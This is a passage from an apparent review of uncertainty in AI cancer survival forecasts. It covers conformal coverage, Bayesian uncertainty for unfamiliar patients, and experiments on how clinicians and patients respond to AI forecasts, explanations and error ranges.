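All the coverage figures for real patients depend on Hong's censoring model, which ignores patients' characteristics. Simulated survival times avoid this problem, and in a simulation with little censoring, the corrected method covered 91.3% of the true times. Hong trained each network only once, so did not measure how much the results would change with different random starting weights.

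A patient may learn little even from accurate bounds. A lung cancer patient would learn that they are 90% likely to live at least 109 days, but not whether they might live for five years. According to *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025), even a refined earlier method tends to give wide intervals at moderate levels such as 50%, so it is not much help with the typical outcome either.

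### Correct on average

The conformal guarantee applies to the average across all patients. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumors and 20% have aggressive ones. If the bounds hold for 98% of the first group and 58% of the second, overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58%, or 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. But the 90% figure would badly mislead a patient with an aggressive tumor.

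Hong tried to fix this with a localized method, which adjusts the bounds separately for groups of patients. Estimated coverage was still below 90% in all 15 groups (low, medium and high predicted risk for each of the five cancers). It ranged from 25% for low-risk patients with papillary kidney cancer to 80% for high-risk patients with clear cell kidney cancer. Sparse data probably explain part of the low coverage. Hong used about a tenth of the 270 patients with papillary kidney cancer for calibration at a time, which leaves roughly nine in each risk group.

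The networks in that test divided follow-up into only four intervals. Using 16 intervals brought overall coverage for clear cell kidney cancer and lung cancer to about 89%, but coverage in the worst group was still 74% and 77%, respectively.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. With the 19 calibration patients in the earlier example, there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage of the hospital's bounds is below 80%. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025) proposes bounds designed to reach the target coverage with high probability for the hospital's own dataset, although this guarantee too is only approximate until the dataset is large.

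### Patients unlike the training data

An uncertainty estimate would be especially valuable for a patient unlike any in the model's training data. Loya and colleagues tested whether the forecasts of a Bayesian neural network for breast cancer were more uncertain for such patients. When they trained it only on patients over 60, the spread of its forecasts was 110% higher for younger patients than for other patients over 60. When they trained a network on patients with low-stage cancer, the spread was 43% higher for patients with higher-stage cancer.

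Ruhe and colleagues found a similar pattern with a Bayesian network that predicts whether intensive care patients will die in the hospital, though it is not a survival model. They left 7,821 newborns out of the training data and replaced features that would easily identify them, such as weight and age, with typical adult values. The network's uncertainty was still about 230% higher for the newborns. It was 130% higher for an ethnic minority that they had also left out.

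These are averages for whole groups, but a doctor needs a warning about one patient, and individual scores could overlap a great deal even if the averages differ. Part of the increase may also come from converting log-odds to probabilities. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the log-odds becomes about 1 percentage point when the forecast is 95% and 5 points when it is 50%. Patients with higher-stage cancer would have a wider spread for this reason alone if their predicted survival was closer to 50%. Loya and colleagues also do not report whether the forecasts were less accurate for the unfamiliar patients.

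Ruhe and colleagues did compare uncertainty with error, though for patients in general. The most uncertain fifth of patients contributed about 20 times as much to the total prediction error as the most certain fifth. This too is partly built in, because when the versions of a network disagree strongly, their average forecast cannot be close to 0% or 100%. A doctor could find many of the same patients by looking for forecasts near 50%.

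By design, the evidential model's precision falls as patients get farther from the prototypes, so the model should flag unfamiliar patients without repeated runs. Unlike Loya and Ruhe, Huang and colleagues did not test this by holding back a group of real patients.

Standard conformal prediction gives no such warning. The correction in the earlier example is 4 months for every new patient, however unusual, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies if the new patients differ from the calibration patients. Shin, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift*, address this by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. They report robust coverage in simulations and on one real dataset. Weighting can help when a hospital's patients are older on average than the calibration patients, but not with newborns if the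 calibration set contains none.

Hong also applied bounds calibrated on one collection of tumor slides to patients from another. Estimated coverage stayed at 96% or higher for all three cancers tested, although one group included only ten deaths. For lung cancer, the typical bound was 54 days, compared with 120 days after recalibration on local patients. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere may therefore need outcomes from its own patients to get bounds long enough to be useful.

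Ruhe and colleagues also found that they could use their Bayesian network's uncertainty to identify likely errors in a separate tree-based model trained on the same data. A hospital could in principle use its most accurate model for forecasts and a Bayesian network to flag forecasts that may be wrong. Someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a warning and how doctors should respond.

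## Experiments that show clinicians a prognosis, an explanation or an error range

An explanation or error range helps patients only if their doctors respond to it sensibly. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians the same cases with and without the extra information and comparing the answers. Such experiments are a better guide than interviews, since people often misjudge their own behavior.

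### Oncologists and an unexplained forecast

*The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of an opaque prognosis. In the study, 51 American oncologists read descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer and estimated how many months each would live. They also said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and whether they would discuss advance care planning, which covers the patient's wishes for future treatment. They then read a one-sentence forecast from "a predictive algorithm" and answered again. The algorithm was hypothetical, and the forecast gave no reasons.

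For each patient, each oncologist saw a forecast that gave a range of months (such as 18 to 24), a comparison with the oncologist's other patients (such as "a poor prognosis"), or both.

| Forecast shown | Survival estimates scored as accurate |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9% |
| Comparison only | 56.8% |
| Range only | 82.3% |
| Range and comparison | 88.2% |
| Average of the three forms | 75.8% |

The average gain of 20.9 percentage points shows how readily the oncologists adopted the forecast, not that it made them better at predicting survival. Parikh and colleagues took survival times from the Lung Cancer Prognostic Index, a published risk score, and adjusted them with the help of five oncologists. They treated the resulting times as correct and built the displayed ranges around them. For one patient, the correct answer was 21 months, and any estimate within a third of that, from 14 to 28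 months, counted as accurate. An oncologist who repeated any number from the displayed range of 18 to 24 months was therefore certain to be scored as accurate. Oncologists who saw only the comparison had no number to repeat, and their scores barely changed.

The result is still informative about whether clinicians use an opaque forecast. The oncologists knew nothing about how the algorithm worked, yet most gave an estimate close to its forecast. If opacity had led them to reject it, accuracy would have stayed near 55%. But their survey answers had no consequences for patients. Every forecast was also plausible, so the experiment could not show whether the oncologists would have rejected a bad one, which appropriate reliance also requires.

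Their recommendations changed by only 1.3 percentage points for advance care planning and 0.7 points for palliative care, or about two answers and one answer out of 153. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98% of the oncologists already recommended planning and 94% recommended palliative care, which left little room for an increase. The rates were lower for the patient with the best prognosis, at 65% and 43%, but a forecast that a patient will probably live for three years gives little reason to refer them sooner. Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients whatever the forecast, so these were poor cases for testing whether a forecast changes decisions.

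Parikh and colleagues conclude that predictions without explanations are unlikely to improve prognosis meaningfully, and recommend prioritizing explainability. Their experiment does not support this. The unexplained forecasts did change oncologists' survival estimates. No oncologist received an explanation, so nobody knows whether one would have changed more decisions.

### A forecast that bears on the treatment

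Forecasts without explanations can also change decisions, at least in hypothetical cases. In *Understanding of prognosis in non-metastatic prostate cancer* (2019), Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues randomly divided 190 clinicians, mostly urologists, into two groups. Each clinician judged 12 invented men whose prostate cancer had not spread. They saw only the clinical details for the first six men, and also saw forecasts from PREDICT Prostate for the other six. The two groups saw forecasts for opposite halves of the cases.

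PREDICT Prostate is a conventional survival model, not a neural network. It estimates a man's chance of surviving 15 years and how much radical treatment, such as surgery, would improve that chance. On average, the clinicians' estimates of this improvement were more than five times the model's.

Clinicians who saw the forecasts were less likely to recommend radical treatment in 11 of the 12 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant difference, on average. For a 75-year-old man with a small, moderately aggressive tumor, the average likelihood of recommending treatment was 32.5% without the forecast and 19.1% with it.

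Several things could explain why these forecasts affected decisions and those in the lung cancer study did not. PREDICT Prostate estimates the benefit of the treatment the clinicians were considering, and guidelines had not already settled the choice. Thurtle and colleagues also compared different clinicians, so nobody had to reverse a recommendation they had just made. Parikh and colleagues suspect that their oncologists, who would have had to, stuck to their first decisions for that reason.

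Most of the clinicians said the prostate forecasts were similar to what they had expected, although their own estimates of the benefit were much higher. They may not have noticed how much the forecasts influenced them. Asking doctors whether a model would change their practice could therefore give a misleading answer.

Whether this change in use was appropriate depends on the model. PREDICT Prostate ranks men well, with a C-index of about 0.84, but the C-index doesn't measure whether it estimates the benefit of treatment correctly. Thurtle and colleagues note that the clinicians' optimism does not match the evidence from randomized trials, so the shift away from treatment looks reasonable. However, they measured only the recommendations that clinicians stated for invented patients.

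### Adding reasons to the result

To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to show some clinicians the result alone. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* made this comparison with a decision-support score that does not forecast survival times. Adding an explanation did not significantly change participants' trust or satisfaction, or improve their sense of understanding how the tool had reached its recommendation.

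Explanations may matter to some people in ways the average does not show. Participants who felt a stronger need to know the contributing factors tended to think the score alone would be less helpful for making safe decisions (correlation −0.65), although most participants were at least slightly positive about it. The explanation may also have helped in cases where participants were less sure what to do, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. The intensive care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues likewise valued explanations most for difficult cases.

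Doctors might care more about a tool as a whole than about the reasons for one result. Kim, Ryan and colleagues tested this in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026) with 420 American family doctors and internists and a fictional tool called MedAssist, which advised them on prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an attention disorder assessment. Giving some physicians more information about the tool did not significantly affect their confidence in their decisions or their belief that the tool had improved care.

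Physicians who had already used AI or knew a lot about it rated the tool's contribution higher, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues see this as a reason to train physicians in AI. That may be sensible, but the study did not assign anyone to gain experience, and physicians who like AI are probably more likely to have tried it. All the outcomes were stated opinions and choices in a scenario with no right answer, so the experiment did not measure real use or appropriate reliance.

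Clinicians can follow advice more often while reporting less trust in it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed sore throats remotely. Some had advice from an AI model, and others had the Centor score, a short point score that doctors already use. Clinicians were more likely to agree with the AI's advice than with the Centor score, but they trusted some forms of the AI's advice less. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, gives average trust ratings of 4.95 for the Centor score, 4.65 for AI advice shown with the model's performance figures, and 4.62 for AI advice shown with each variable's contribution.

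The Centor score is readable, but it is also familiar and endorsed by medical organizations, so its higher rating may have little to do with readability. The review also notes that the AI's advice was always correct in this experiment. Agreeing with it more often therefore made the clinicians more accurate, but would have led to errors with a worse model. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues similarly found that clinicians relied on AI advice even though they said they were skeptical of it.

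None of these experiments tested a deep survival model. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested AICare, a system that uses a neural network to follow a patient's risk over many visits. AICare shows the risk as a curve over time, lists the most influential factors, compares the patient with others, and adds a recommendation written by a language model. The researchers chose this design after clinicians rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the disease had developed.

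Sixteen clinicians tried the system on kidney patients or on pregnancies at risk of premature birth. Their confidence in their diagnoses rose and their mental workload fell, but their accuracy was about the same as in the baseline condition. Greater confidence without greater accuracy may do harm, because a doctor who feels surer of a mistake has less reason to check it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in accuracy in either direction. The explanations, the risk curve and the written recommendation appeared together, so we can't tell which of them raised confidence.

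Senior clinicians also looked into the data more actively and tried to challenge the AI's reasoning, while junior clinicians used that reasoning to organize their own. An explanation might therefore help senior clinicians catch the AI's errors but lead junior clinicians to repeat them, although Zhu and colleagues report no test results on this when they describe the two styles.

### How often clinicians catch a wrong answer

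A study can measure appropriate reliance only if the model is sometimes wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* (Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues, 2024) tested a tree-based model that estimates whether a patient's irregular heartbeat has lasted for more than a year. This task concerns the past rather than future survival, but it has a known answer. Ten cardiologists assessed 44 patients, then reassessed them after seeing the model's answer and a SHAP explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.6%.

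The model alone was right for 36 of the 44 patients, or 81.8%, so the cardiologists would have done better by copying it every time. In the second round, their answers differed from the model's in 17.3% of cases. The question had only two possible answers, so whenever a cardiologist and the model disagreed, one of them was right. This makes it possible to work out how the average cardiologist treated the model's answers:

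| | Model right (36 patients) | Model wrong (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist gave the same answer | 30.0 | 6.4 |
| Cardiologist gave the other answer | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The average cardiologist corrected only a fifth of the model's errors, and when they disagreed with the model, they were wrong about four times in five. Greater trust would have stopped cardiologists from overriding the model when it was right, but it would also have led them to accept more of its errors.

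Shimoo and colleagues then showed these results to ten other cardiologists, so that they would know how limited their own judgment was likely to be, and gave them the same test. This group's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.2%. By the same calculation, they too corrected about a fifth of the model's errors, and they disagreed with slightly more of its correct answers. Even with the SHAP explanations, neither group could reliably tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. The explanations may still have helped a little, but we can't tell because no group saw the answers without them.

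Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from experience which predictions to ignore, using an invented disease and drug. An AI system labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The 105 physicians in the first experiment decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

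The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Their own treatment choices had made the labels look true, because at those rates a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but about 14 of the others. To discover the error, the physician would have had to compare recovery among treated patients only.

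The second experiment used a drug that had no effect. The physicians again tended to trust the labels and failed to realize this. Vinas and colleagues gave no explanations and withheld all other information about the patients, so the physicians had less information than they would in a clinic. But they saw every outcome immediately, whereas a doctor using a survival model may wait years for one. A pessimistic forecast can also come true because the doctor withholds treatment, as one of the neurosurgeons interviewed about glioblastoma feared.

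Here too, stated trust predicted behavior poorly. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did.

Physicians can also over-rely on a system that shows its reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares language models and counts an answer as trusted when a physician ranks it first out of three. For a model that showed its steps and its use of tools, physicians trusted an incorrect answer in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in only five. The combined error rate was still lower than for a model that reasoned without tools. Physicians preferred the reasoning of the model that showed its steps in 265 cases, but ranked its final answer first in only 153 of these (58%). The two error counts are only rough measures of what a physician would do with one model, because a physician who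 found a correct answer acceptable but ranked it second would count as distrusting it.

### Error ranges on the screen

Doctors should rely more on forecasts they know to be fairly certain and less on those they know to be uncertain, so a good display might leave their average trust unchanged. Suppose a model makes ten forecasts with narrow ranges, nine of them right, and ten with wide ranges, five of them right. If a display raised a doctor's trust in the first ten and lowered it equally in the second ten, a questionnaire about overall trust in the model might show no effect, even though the doctor was relying on the model more sensibly.

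In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) showed radiation oncologists and residents something close to a prognosis with an error range. Their software, ARCliDS, uses a neural network to estimate the chance that a given radiation dose will control a tumor and the chance that it will damage healthy tissue, but it does not predict survival times. Clinicians first chose a dose for the remaining sessions of a patient's treatment. They then saw the software's recommended dose, the estimated outcomes for a range of doses, and graphs of the uncertainty in both, and could change their choice.

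The clinicians changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer (57%) and 34 of 72 for liver cancer (47%). They agreed more with recommendations they rated as more trustworthy, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.70. But one clinician gave every lung cancer recommendation the highest trust rating and changed none of the doses. Another changed no lung cancer doses because several trials had found no benefit from higher ones, but was willing to follow the software for liver cancer. More transparency about how the software chose doses might not have changed that clinician's mind, since the objection was to the higher doses themselves.

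All participants saw the same uncertainty graphs, so the study cannot show what effect the graphs had. Some written comments suggest that clinicians did look at them. One concern about the lung cancer estimates was that the error bars were small and the predicted damage hardly changed with large changes in dose. A narrow range that clinicians find implausible may lower their trust instead of raising it.

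It is also unclear whether the new doses were better, because nobody knows what the right doses were. Niraula and colleagues scored each dose by multiplying the chance of controlling the tumor by the chance of avoiding damage. A dose with an 80% chance of control and a 10% chance of damage would score 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. The median score fell by about 0.001 for the changed lung cancer doses and rose by about 0.003 for the liver cancer doses. These differences are tiny. Both chances also come from the software's own predictions, so the study used the tool it was testing as the standard for judging the tool's users, as did the study by Parikh and colleagues.

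Two experiments varied the uncertainty display, though neither involved a prognosis. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis on fat-suppressed T2-weighted*, nine physicians reviewed outlines of diseased tissue that a neural network had drawn on MRI scans. When they also saw the network's uncertainty, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they finished each review in about 39 seconds instead of 45. Among residents, the least experienced group, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. The physicians may have been faster because they concentrated on the doubtful areas or because they checked everything less carefully. These results do not show whether they caught more of the network's mistakes.

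*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), which concerns hospital staffing, not patients, found the opposite effect on confidence. Participants felt less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty in a forecast than when they saw the forecast alone. Showing them how well past forecasts had performed did not significantly restore their confidence. Their confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task.

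The two findings are compatible because trust in an AI's work is different from confidence in one's own decision. A clinician can think better of a model because it reports its uncertainty and still feel less sure what to do. In a prognosis, lower confidence may be the right response. If a survival forecast of 0.51 has an interval from 0.10 to 0.90, a doctor who feels as sure as before has not taken the interval into account.

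Few studies check clinicians' answers against the truth. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only two that tested the effect of showing clinicians the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnoses overall but made them worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. In the other, experts benefited from explanations of low-certainty recommendations, but less experienced clinicians did not.

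The first result is especially worrying for deep survival models because their stated uncertainty can be wrong, as the coverage tests showed. A narrow interval around a bad forecast could do more harm than no interval.

### Counting the experiments

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, most of which concerned diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covered 51 studies of explanations for X-rays and other medical images and set no minimum study size. Both reviews counted how often explanations helped.

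| Review | Outcome | Assessments | Improved | Mixed | No effect | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ud Din and colleagues | Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Protection against wrong AI answers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Trust and similar attitudes | 10 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Accuracy or other performance | 13 | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |

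(For trust, "improved" means that it rose, whether or not the AI deserved it.)

The imaging review is much more favorable to explanations, but its evidence is weaker. Nearly two-thirds of its studies (33 of 51) had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Some of the improvements in decisions also come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

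Jackson and colleagues summarize their findings as showing that explanations increased trust, but this happened in only four of ten studies. In two of the decreases, the AI was wrong and the explanation rightly made clinicians more suspicious. It would be a mistake to count these decreases as failures, or every increase as a success.

Thirteen of the studies in the review separated correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic accuracy, though clinicians followed it less often than correct advice. In two studies, experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. In three studies, explanations increased the harm by leading clinicians to accept wrong answers.

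How strange an explanation looks probably determines whether it reveals an error or hides it. A heat map that highlights the edge of an X-ray instead of the lung is an obvious warning. An explanation of a survival forecast is less likely to reveal an error, because age and disease stage sound like good reasons even for a wrong forecast, and the doctor has no image to check them against.

More detailed explanations do not necessarily help clinicians. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, adding layers of explanation made the output harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy without affecting trust. Clinicians may also prefer an explanation that does not stop them from following wrong advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with an explanation based on decision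 trees and with a Bayesian network for predicting which COVID-19 patients needed to go to the hospital. Ud Din and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, and report that the clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases and followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its advice was deliberately wrong.

The two imaging studies that did improve safety changed how clinicians worked with the AI. One deliberately made it harder for clinicians to accept the AI's answer without thinking. The other presented contrasting explanations, like the arguments of opposing sides in a trial. Clinicians using a survival model could similarly give their own estimate first, then see the strongest reasons the patient might live longer than forecast and the strongest reasons the patient might die sooner.

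## Experiments with patients and the public on explanations and uncertainty

Patients are usually less able to judge a forecast than their doctors are, because they have not followed hundreds of similar cases and many people find percentages hard to interpret. An explanation or error range that helps an oncologist could confuse a patient or reassure them without good reason. Researchers have tested this mostly with hypothetical cases and people who were not ill.

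### Two ways to explain a cancer risk

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared SHAP with occlusion, a simpler method, for explaining QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms and other facts. QCancer is not a neural network and does not forecast survival. Some of the same researchers had earlier shown family doctors a chart of how much each variable counted in QCancer's estimate. The chart did not make the doctors trust or follow the tool more, and the researchers suspected that the doctors had not understood the chart.

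One of the invented patients, Joyce Acorn, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, trouble swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%. Occlusion sets one variable at a time to the value for a healthy 40-year-old woman and records how much the risk changes. If Joyce could swallow normally, her risk would be 1.1%, so occlusion attributes 30.8 percentage points to that symptom. It attributes 28.7 points to her age and 22.1 to the indigestion.

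The six contributions on Joyce's screen add up to about 108 points, more than three times the risk they explain. This happens because the factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of them removes much of the risk. SHAP contributions add up to the total they explain, but they are harder to put into words.

The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients and occlusion explanations for two others. Half saw the occlusion explanations as charts, and the other half saw them as text. All participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher each form of occlusion explanation scored than the SHAP charts.

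| Rating | Public: chart | Public: text | Students: chart | Students: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | +0.04 | +0.80* | +0.51 | +0.67* |
| Trust in the explanation | +0.39 | +0.46* | +0.57* | +0.23 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

Among the public, the text version raised ratings of both clarity and trust. The students found the text clearer, but only the chart significantly increased their trust, so the two ratings did not always rise together. The advantage of text may also have little to do with occlusion. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in text form because they saw no faithful way to write it.

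They also tested whether people understood the percentages by asking them to pick the correct meaning from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A typical member of the public had about a 32% chance of choosing correctly for SHAP and 24% for occlusion. For a typical student, the chance was 24% for SHAP and 39% for occlusion, and only the 39% was reliably better than guessing. One wrong but natural-sounding description called each percentage the portion of the risk associated with that factor, which would make the parts of Joyce's risk larger than the whole.

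Most participants could still identify the most important factor. On the four questions about this, 72% of the public and 86% of the students answered at least three correctly. However, participants generally could not interpret the numbers, and they overestimated their understanding, rating it middling to fairly high.

Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation raises trust compared with none. Participants also rated their trust in the explanation, not in the forecast, and they made no decisions. The lack of decisions matters because, as Rago and colleagues point out, an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how well intensive care doctors felt they understood an explanation and how much it influenced their behavior.

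### What nurses said about AI before surgery

Some patients may care less about how a model works than about who is responsible for the decision. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) randomly assigned 120 patients awaiting surgery in Türkiye to one of two short conversations with a nurse. In one, the nurse explained that AI may support health professionals but does not replace them, that the care team remains responsible, and that general information from AI has to be interpreted for each patient. The other was equally long but covered only routine preparation.

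Just before surgery, anxiety on a scale from 4 to 20 averaged 9.3 after the conversation about AI and 12.5 after the routine one. Patients who had heard about AI also reported more trust in the clinical team. Anxiety fell by at least two points in 48 of 60 patients after the AI conversation and in 1 of 60 after the routine one. This is a surprisingly large difference for five to seven minutes of conversation. The patients and nurses knew which conversation each patient had had, and Gökmen and Demir Gökmen warn that expectations and a desire to please may have exaggerated the difference.

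The trial is evidence about how staff talk about AI. No AI system was involved in these patients' care, and the trial did not test a prognosis, so its results can't guide the choice between an opaque forecast and an interpretable one.

### Replacing a number with a range

*Communicating uncertainty in cancer prognosis* (2019) reviewed 222 online cancer prognosis tools and found that 90% described aleatory uncertainty with numbers, such as a chance of survival. Experiments on epistemic uncertainty usually replace a single number with a range.

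Paul Han and colleagues presented a person's lifetime risk of bowel cancer as either 9% or "5% to 13%". According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the range increased worry. Worry was higher when the information came as text instead of a picture, and among people who were less optimistic by nature.

Dutch researchers later used the same figures with 239 adults aged 45 or over, who imagined being a person with a certain lifestyle and family history. Half entered that person's details into an online calculator and received a "personal" risk. The others saw the same figure described as the general risk. Overall, the range had no significant effect on worry or perceived risk. Among people with a personal estimate, however, the range made the risk seem higher. It also increased their worry, though this effect fell just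 short of statistical significance. The range did not make the estimate less credible.

That interaction matters for survival models, whose forecasts are always personal. But the participants saw only the range, without the 9%, so some may have focused on the 13%. Reading "About 9%, and probably between 5% and 13%" might have worried them less. A 9% risk of a future disease is also very different from a 51% chance of being alive in five years, and nobody in the experiment was at special risk.

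Ranges can also make information harder to understand. When 120 first-year psychology students saw a range instead of a single figure for a health risk, they understood the risk less accurately, and a wide range made it seem higher. Education may affect how people respond to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. The graph's confidence interval confused the less-educated groups and reduced their trust in the information. Women in the more-educated groups accepted the interval more readily and generally thought patients should see it.

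*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* concludes that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly lower trust in a figure without harming trust in its source. A doctor who admits that a forecast is imprecise would then lose little of a patient's trust. But the effect depends on the source. The review of uncertainty describes older experiments on environmental hazards in which giving a range made the government seem more honest to some people and less competent or truthful to others.

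Better pictures do not seem to solve the problem of understanding. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) showed 1,300 British adults a report for a fictional woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant. The report gave her cancer risks as ranges, such as "2 to 5 out of 8" for ovarian cancer. Some people read only the text. Others also saw eight small figures, with the uncertain ones shaded gray, fading from black to gray, or marked with arrows.

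The four formats did not differ in how well people understood the main messages, such as that Carla's risk was higher than average. When Recchia and colleagues pooled the three kinds of picture, people who had seen a picture remembered the size of the risk somewhat better than those who had only read the text. Seeing a picture explained about 2% of the variation in memory scores. Every participant was given a range, so the experiment could not test whether giving one helps.

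### A range of survival times

A patient who asks how long they have left may want a different kind of range. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* calls a single-number answer "as misleading as it is unsympathetic" and recommends the simple rule that about half of similar patients live for between half and double the predicted median. If the median is 12 months, the doctor can say that about half of such patients live for 6 to 24 months. This range describes aleatory uncertainty but not the epistemic uncertainty about whether 12 months is the right median.

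In a Dutch experiment, 1,036 adults without cancer watched one of eight videos in which an oncologist talks to a man with incurable esophageal cancer. The oncologist either gave survival times, said that survival was unpredictable, or did not discuss survival. Viewers who heard survival times were no more anxious or hopeless than those who heard no discussion of survival, and they were more satisfied than those who heard that survival was unpredictable. Adding best-case and worst-case survival times made no difference to any outcome.

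The experiment may have missed an effect of those extra scenarios, because 60% of the viewers who heard none believed that they had heard some. Viewers also watched an actor receive bad news, which is much easier than receiving it themselves. Those who tolerated uncertainty poorly felt more anxious after numbers than after vague words, and the 9% who would rather not know their life expectancy valued the prognosis less.

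In *Exploring Cancer Survivor Needs and Preferences for Communicating Personalized Cancer Statistics*, focus group participants disagreed about whether to show imprecision in survival statistics. Some thought it would be too confusing, while others thought it would help patients see that the figures were only a rough guide. Breast cancer survivors wanted to see the imprecision mainly when the figure was poor or came from a small group. One of them, looking at a five-year survival rate of 44%, said that with a wide range "you could still be on the positive side".

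Her reasoning is humane, but it mixes up the two kinds of range. Suppose the interval around a 44% chance of survival runs from 30% to 58%. The patient will either live or die, and the interval shows only how uncertain the estimate is. The chance of survival might really be 58%, but it might equally be 30%. A patient could therefore take comfort from an interval that gives no reason for optimism.

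### Patients with a treatment to choose

The same confusion occurs in real consultations. In *Disclosing the uncertainty associated with prognostic estimates in breast cancer*, Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues (2017) studied 198 Dutch women with early breast cancer who were discussing chemotherapy or hormone treatment with an oncologist. The oncologists used Adjuvant!, an online tool that estimates ten-year survival with and without treatment. Adjuvant! is not a neural network, and it gives single figures without intervals.

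The oncologists mentioned some kind of uncertainty in 97 of the 197 recorded consultations (49%). Of their 107 remarks, 84 were about being unable to know what would happen to an individual woman. Only 23 were about the limits of the estimate itself, and some of these were vague, such as the comment that statistics always have a margin. Yet nine of the 19 oncologists who answered a questionnaire said they often or always discussed such limits.

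In interviews within a week of the consultation, the researchers asked 115 of the women whether the figures were exact or could be higher or lower. Many thought they were being asked whether the oncologist had calculated correctly. The 100 women who gave an answer made 178 comments about uncertainty, and only 63 (35%) concerned imprecision. About one patient in ten seemed unaware that the figures were imperfect. The interviewers skipped the question for another 29 women who seemed too upset or had understood too little of the probabilities, so the results probably overstate how well patients in general understood the uncertainty.

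Engelhardt and colleagues ran an observational study and did not vary what the oncologists said, so they could not measure whether a clear error range would have changed a woman's trust, worry or choice of treatment.

### The dispute over telling patients the error range

Opponents of showing the range argue that a survival forecast already expresses uncertainty. A patient who hears of a 70% chance of survival knows that they may not survive, and an interval around the 70% adds a second layer of uncertainty, which Riley and colleagues concede "may often be an unnecessary complication". The collaboration that sets international standards for patient decision aids also urges caution, because this second layer can be distressing and hard to understand. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, some interviewees called the range around a risk calculator's score superfluous, possibly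 because they already assumed that the score was uncertain. Doubt about the data behind the score did affect their trust.

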